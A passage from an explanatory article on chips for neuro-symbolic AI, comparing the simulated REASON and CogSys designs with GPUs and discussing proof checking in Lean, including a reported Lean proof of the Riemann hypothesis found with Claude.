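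The processor's arithmetic units form trees. To solve a SAT problem, a controller at the top sends a guess down to all the leaves, which check different clauses at the same time and send any consequences back up. Doubling the number of leaves adds only one step to the path. The clauses that a variable might affect form a linked list, so the chip follows pointers from one to the next, as a Lisp program would. If a clause isn't in on-chip memory, the chip starts fetching it and meanwhile works on other consequences waiting in a queue. In the paper's example, the chip finds a contradiction in the 22nd cycle. The controller then cancels the fetch still in progress and empties the queue.

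Wan and colleagues report that REASON was 12 times as fast as the A6000 and 50 times as fast as the Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots, while using 2.1 watts. It was only 1.6 times as fast as an A100. The CogSys design was up to about 90 times as fast as small devices but only 1.43 times as fast as an A100. The large speedups therefore depend heavily on comparing the new chips with weaker GPUs, although both designs would use far less energy than any of these GPUs.

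REASON also exists only as a design. The group laid out the circuit for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process and simulated its speed, whereas the GPU times were measured on real hardware. A simulated chip can still run into manufacturing, software or cooling problems that engineers have already solved for commercial GPUs.

The 12-fold figure is also hard to reconcile with the profiles. On the A6000, the neural part took at least 36% of the running time in each of the six systems. If the GPU still had to do that work, even an infinitely fast logic chip could make each system at most 2.8 times as fast. The comparison presumably leaves out some of the neural work or includes a speedup of that work too.

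REASON might avoid the shortage of buyers that hurt Symbolics. It would take up only 6 square millimetres, about 1% of the area of the A6000's chip, so a GPU manufacturer could add something like it to a product that people already buy for neural networks.

### Proof checking on ordinary CPUs

Many users don't need a logic chip, because they can run the neural network on GPUs and the symbolic program on a CPU. The most successful example is the proof assistant Lean, which is both a programming language and a program that checks mathematical proofs written in that language. In the loan example, a proof that Smith's loan is risky would apply rule 3 to a proof that the burden is heavy and a proof that the position is shaky. Lean checks that both proofs have exactly the form rule 3 requires, then checks each of them the same way until it reaches the axioms. Formulas in Lean are trees with many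 different shapes, so checking them resembles running McCarthy's Lisp programs much more than multiplying matrices.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found the proof with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it was correct.

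Those dates limit how long the checking could have taken. Even a check lasting two full days would have averaged about 100 lines per second across all the computers the checkers used. A version with 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original length, appeared five days after the release. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Some lines of Lean take much longer to check than others, so the checking time may not have fallen as much as the length.

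The mismatch between symbolic programs and GPUs hardly matters for proof checking. Lean only has to check a finished proof once, and waiting a day for the result is trivial when the problem had been open since 1859. A system that tries thousands of proofs needs far more checking, but the attempts are independent, so a laboratory can spread them over as many CPUs as it can rent.

It matters more when the neural and symbolic parts have to take turns many times a second. Wan and colleagues estimate that passing data between CPU and GPU adds more than 15% to the running time of such systems, and that the symbolic parts make poor use of a CPU's many cores. They say Ctrl-G would need hundreds of reasoning steps per second to respond promptly to someone editing text, but on a desktop GPU it takes over five minutes to finish one task. A robot that had to reason about its next movement would face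 the same difficulty. AlphaGeometry is somewhere in between, since its language model and deduction program take turns, but olympiad problems don't have to be solved in under a second.
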